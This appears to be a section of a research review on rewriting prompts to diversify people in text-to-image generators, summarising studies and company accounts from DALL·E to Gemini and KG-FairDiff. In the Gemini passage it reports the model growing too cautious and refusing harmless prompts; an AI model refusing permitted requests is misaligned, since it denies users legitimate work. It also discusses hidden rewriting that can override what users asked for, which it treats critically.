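share of women = q × f + (1 − q) × (1 − m)

Here q is the share of rewritten prompts that describe a woman, f is how often the generator draws a woman when the prompt specifies one, and m is how often it draws a man when the prompt specifies one. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's images matched the gender stated in a caption 98% of the time. If f and m are both 0.98, setting q to 0.5 gives an even split. Setting it to 0.16, women's share of American engineers, gives about 17% women. The generator's bias toward drawing engineers as men has little effect, because the prompt now states the gender.

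Larger generators may need prompt rewriting more and also respond to it better. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared widely used models with 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters. The larger models were better at drawing varied attributes on request, but their images varied less by default. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) saw a similar loss of variety in Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 drew only one gender for two of ten occupations, while the later Stable Diffusion XL did so for eight.

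### From DALL·E 2 to Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique "applied at the system level" to prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The announcement doesn't explain how it works. In the company's tests, users were 12 times as likely as before to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Since the new rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate must have been about 8% or less.

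Some users soon suspected that OpenAI was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts at random, according to NBC News' *No quick fix*. One clue was that some pictures contained words nobody had asked for. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of problems with AI systems, Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. Hidden additions would explain the words in the pictures, though OpenAI's announcement neither confirms nor rules out such additions.

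OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In an early trial, the people in its pictures were mostly white, young and female, so the company changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more varied people. It also tried having a second language model rewrite ChatGPT's text. On OpenAI's own test of how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, the original instructions scored 60.8, the new ones 64.0, and the new ones plus a second rewrite as much as 77.1. The company released the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version had about a fifth of the largest improvement OpenAI measured.

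The rewriter sometimes added people where they made no sense. In a scene about tiny potato kings, it put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change the meaning of a prompt, add its own biases and go against what a user wants.

In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, within about three weeks of adding it. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

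*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation of the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for prompts such as "football players", but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

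A rewriter that ignores historical context would lead to the same pictures. But Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean hidden instructions, further training of the model or both. The Gemini case is therefore good evidence that a diversity measure needs to account for context, but weaker evidence about rewriting.

### The cost to historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it, such as the soldiers in a battle. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present. Two annotators checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

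The researchers had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 draw each group, first with a plain prompt and then with added wording. One addition stated that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender, skin colour or race. The researchers then classified the faces with FairFace and calculated how often the pictures correctly included or left out a given race or gender.

| Prompt for DALL·E 3 | Accuracy on race | Accuracy on gender |
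|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| With diversity wording | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| With diversity wording and facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% |

FairFace has seven racial categories, so 64.9% accuracy means that the average picture had errors in about 2.5 of them even with a plain prompt. The diversity wording raised that to about 3.1. Some of the errors with the plain prompt may be FairFace's own mistakes, or may come from prompt rewriting that OpenAI had already built in, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence than either accuracy figure alone.

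Stable Diffusion 2 responded less, with its accuracy on race falling from 63.7% to 60.8%. (The researchers also tested a second wording, "from diverse gender / racial groups". Its published gender results are identical for the two generators, which suggests a copying error.)

The paper's headline figure is a 182% rise in how far the pictures' diversity exceeded the historical record. This is the average of DALL·E 3's rises of 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender figure is so high partly because it started from a very low level.

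To restore accuracy, Wan and colleagues had a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and add what it found to the prompt. Accuracy then rose slightly above its original level. Telling the language model to think step by step instead raised gender accuracy much less, from 69.7% to 71.8%. The results may somewhat overstate how well the Wikipedia method works, because the researchers used the same search procedure to create the answer key. If a search missed a group, both the new prompt and the answer key could leave it out.

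### Measuring too little and too much diversity

A test made up entirely of historical scenes rewards a rewriter for holding back. To measure both kinds of error, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built DivBench. It has 20 entries that could be anyone, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai". The researchers generated 100 images for each entry and calculated two scores:

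precision = groups correctly shown / all groups shown

recall = groups correctly shown / all groups that should appear

If the pictures for "pope" show both men and women, precision for gender is one half and recall is 1. If the pictures for "CEO" show only men, precision is 1 and recall is one half. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is two-thirds in both cases, so both errors lower the score equally.

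Most of the nine generators rarely added inappropriate groups but left out many that should have appeared. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, had the highest recall and F1 score but also added inappropriate groups more often than the others.

The researchers then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered pictures towards a randomly chosen gender and race, as Fair Diffusion does, whatever the prompt said. The other two used the language model Llama 3 to work out which traits the prompt left open. Llama 3 repeatedly completed a sentence about the person's gender and descent, and the program took a majority vote. One method then applied the steering only to the open traits, and the other wrote the chosen traits into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt had the highest precision, recall and F1 score of the three corrections, and it also beat Firefly on each measure.

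DivBench suggests that a rewriter can increase diversity without causing errors such as female popes, at least for well-known cases. Its 60 entries are too few to show how often a rewriter would make mistakes on the much wider range of prompts that users type. Some of its categories are also debatable. For instance, it lists "olympic medal winner" among the entries with a fixed race.

### Instructions that generators ignore or overdo

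Users can also add diversity wording to a prompt themselves. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this with five generators and five occupations. They made ten pictures from a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a version with diversity instructions. People then labelled the gender and race shown in the pictures. The table gives the percentage of women with and without the instructions for three of the occupations.

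| Generator | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

When the prompt changed, Grok-2 went from drawing only male CEOs to only female ones, but it still drew mostly male athletes. Three of the five generators drew only female nurses with either prompt. Race could change just as completely, with Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses going from all white to all Black and its teachers from all white to all Asian.

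Many of the smaller changes could be chance, because each percentage comes from at most ten pictures, and some, such as 43%, seem to come from only seven. The complete reversals are less likely to be chance, because a generator that drew women half the time would produce pictures of a single gender in only about one of every 500 sets of ten.

The reversals make sense because a generator samples each picture separately, with no record of the people in earlier pictures. A single portrait also can't show a range of people. If the word "diverse" pushes one portrait towards a Black woman, it pushes every portrait the same way. A rewriter that asks for a woman in half the prompts and a man in the rest avoids this, because no single picture has to be diverse.

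### Generators with a language model inside

In some newer generators, a language model is part of the text encoder. It reads the user's prompt together with a built-in system prompt and passes its internal numbers to the image network, sometimes without writing any new text. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared four such generators with four that use older encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "A botanist" to long descriptions, and made ten images for each.

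The researchers' bias score covers gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and runs from 0 for an even mix to 1 if everyone is alike. It excludes any trait the prompt specifies. The generators with language models had higher average scores, and scores rose as prompts became more detailed. One reason may be that the longest prompts already contained stereotypes. When the researchers had a language model expand neutral job titles, it often added words such as "his" or "late 40s".

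The difference between the two groups is less clear than it first appears. When GPT-4o labeled the pictures, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored 0.886, and SANA 1.5, which contains a language model, scored 0.859. The generators also differ in training data and size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect.

Experiments on the system prompt are better evidence about cause. The table gives the scores for plain job titles in two of the generators.

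| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (default system prompt) | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Remove the system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Use a fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewrite the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Use FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Park and colleagues conclude that system prompts strongly shape demographic bias. Removing the default system prompt weakened gender associations in the text embeddings but reduced bias in the images by only about 0.01, so most of the image bias must come from elsewhere in these generators. The fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more biased.

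FairPro, the proposed remedy, has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first lists the stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes instructions to counter them while keeping whatever the user specified. This adds about 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's. FairPro reduced bias more than any other change in the table, but a score of 0.746 is still much closer to uniformity than to an even mix. SANA's pictures also matched these prompts slightly less well.

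Rewriting the user's prompt did almost nothing in this experiment, although it was the best method on DivBench. This is probably because the DivBench rewriter specified gender and race, while the rewriter here changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still leaves both to the generator.

### Looking up stereotypes before rewriting

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) adds a knowledge graph and a check to the rewriting step. The graph is a collection of about 1,200 short statements that link, for example, a job with its stereotype or a culture with its clothing. For each prompt, the program retrieves the five most relevant statements, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new version for bias, inclusivity and cultural fit. The program accepts the version if it scores at least 0.75 and its cosine similarity to the user's prompt is at least 0.80.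 Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

This check is limited because GPT-4o judges its own writing, and it judges only the text, before any image is made. If all five versions fail, the program uses the last one anyway.

The researchers tested 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten images per prompt. They measured racial variety by the effective number of groups:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

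where p is each group's share of the people. It is 1 if everyone belongs to the same group and 7 if seven groups appear equally often. For gender, one of their measures is equivalent to the average distance from an even split for each prompt. A distance of 27 points means a typical split of 77 to 23.

| Generator | Effective number of racial groups | Distance from an even gender split |
|---|---|---|
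| Qwen | 1.56 → 2.82 | 26 → 27 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 → 2.63 | 27 → 21 |
| Zimage | 2.82 → 2.88 | 32 → 20 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 3.38 → 3.92 | 14 → 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 → 3.28 | 23 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 → 3.19 | 11 → 6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 → 3.52 | 9 → 13 |

Racial variety increased in the four generators that started with the least and fell in the three commercial ones that started with the most. The researchers suggest that built-in safety and diversity filters may conflict with the new prompts, and that the retrieved statements sometimes conflict with each other. If so, a rewriter that helps an open model may backfire on a product that already has one.

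Gender balance improved in five of the seven generators, though the one-point figure for Gemini 3 Pro can't be right. That figure is smaller than the imbalance published for all the model's pictures combined, which a proof in the paper shows is impossible. The table omits an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, because its results are identical to those of GPT-Image-1.

*KG-FairDiff* outperformed earlier rewriting methods on most measures. But the researchers didn't test GPT-4o without the knowledge graph, so it is unclear how much the looked-up facts contribute.

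### Specifying clothes

All these studies measure who appears in the pictures. In principle, rewriting the prompt could also reduce sexualization by stating what people are wearing. *CleanVideo* (2026), a method for removing unwanted concepts from video generators, instructs a language model to do this. The model turns "A person stepping out of the shower" into "A person wrapped in a towel stepping out of the shower", and chooses a swimsuit for a pool or a robe for a bedroom. However, the method is designed to erase nudity from prompts that state or imply it, so it doesn't address neutral prompts such as "a photo of a nurse".

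*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) also has a language model remove prohibited content from prompts with as few edits as possible. Its nudity tests count exposed body parts in images generated from I2P and four similar sets of prompts, so they miss the same problems as the tests of concept erasure.

The closest test of clothing words is a case study in which Wu and colleagues added "with clothes" to a prompt that implied sexual content without naming it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still made sexual images, but that prompt was already likely to produce nudity. The clothing audit by Chakraborty and colleagues is more encouraging about ordinary prompts, because naming an occupation removed the gap in bare shoulders between women and men.

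An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as one about a person having a picnic in a park, most noticeably in pictures of women. OpenAI added a classifier that checks each finished picture, rather than relying on prompt rewriting to solve the problem. If the classifier detects sexual content, the system generates the picture again and uses the classifier to steer it away from such content. At launch, 0.7% of prompts chosen to provoke the problem still led to suggestive images. OpenAI doesn't give the rate for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

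Rewriting prompts for diversity could make sexualization worse. Captions containing "Latina" accompany sexual images unusually often in LAION, and naming some Latin American countries raised the "sexy" scores of Stable Diffusion's pictures of women. A rewriter that turns "a woman reading" into "a Latina woman reading" may introduce those associations for a user who never typed the word. Adding "in a wool sweater" might counteract them, but it wouldn't necessarily correct a suggestive pose.

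No good public test shows how adding ethnic terms or clothing to a prompt changes the clothing and poses in the images. Researchers could take everyday prompts about women and men and generate images from each prompt unchanged, with ethnic terms added, with clothing added, and with both. People could then rate clothing and pose separately. The test should also include prompts about swimmers and dancers, to check that the rewriter doesn't cover up people whose clothes are meant to be revealing.

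### Who controls the rewriting

Rewriting prompts is much cheaper than training a new generator on filtered data. A developer can change the rewriting instructions without retraining the model and withdraw them if they fail. Rewriting also works on closed models because it needs no access to the weights. These advantages matter most for commercial generators, where outsiders can't filter the data or edit the model.

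But a user who doesn't know about the rewriting can't tell whether a strange picture came from the generator or from words that someone else added. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting the user choose the mix of people to aim for, such as an even mix or the makeup of a country's workforce. A language model looks up the statistics, and the program records its sources, its confidence and every rewritten prompt. If it finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", it uses an even mix of six skin types unless the user chooses another.

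The program then divides the pictures between groups in the chosen proportions. In one example, the target for doctors is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A set of 20 pictures would therefore show 11 white doctors, four Asian, one Black and four from other groups. Fixed quotas avoid the chance imbalances that random choices can produce in a small set.

Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts on four older generators, and skin tones moved toward the target. They claim only that people can see and dispute the target, not that any particular target is fair. A record of sources helps people do this, though someone still has to check that the language model has quoted the sources correctly.

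Rewriting a prompt doesn't change what the generator has learned, and the added words can bring in other associations. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed too. In another OpenAI example, describing a guitarist as Asian also made the violinist beside him look Asian, while describing him as African had no such effect on her. Park and colleagues found that "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A rewriter can specify more of these details, but it has to anticipate each one. Anyone who runs an open model without the rewriter also gets the old defaults back.
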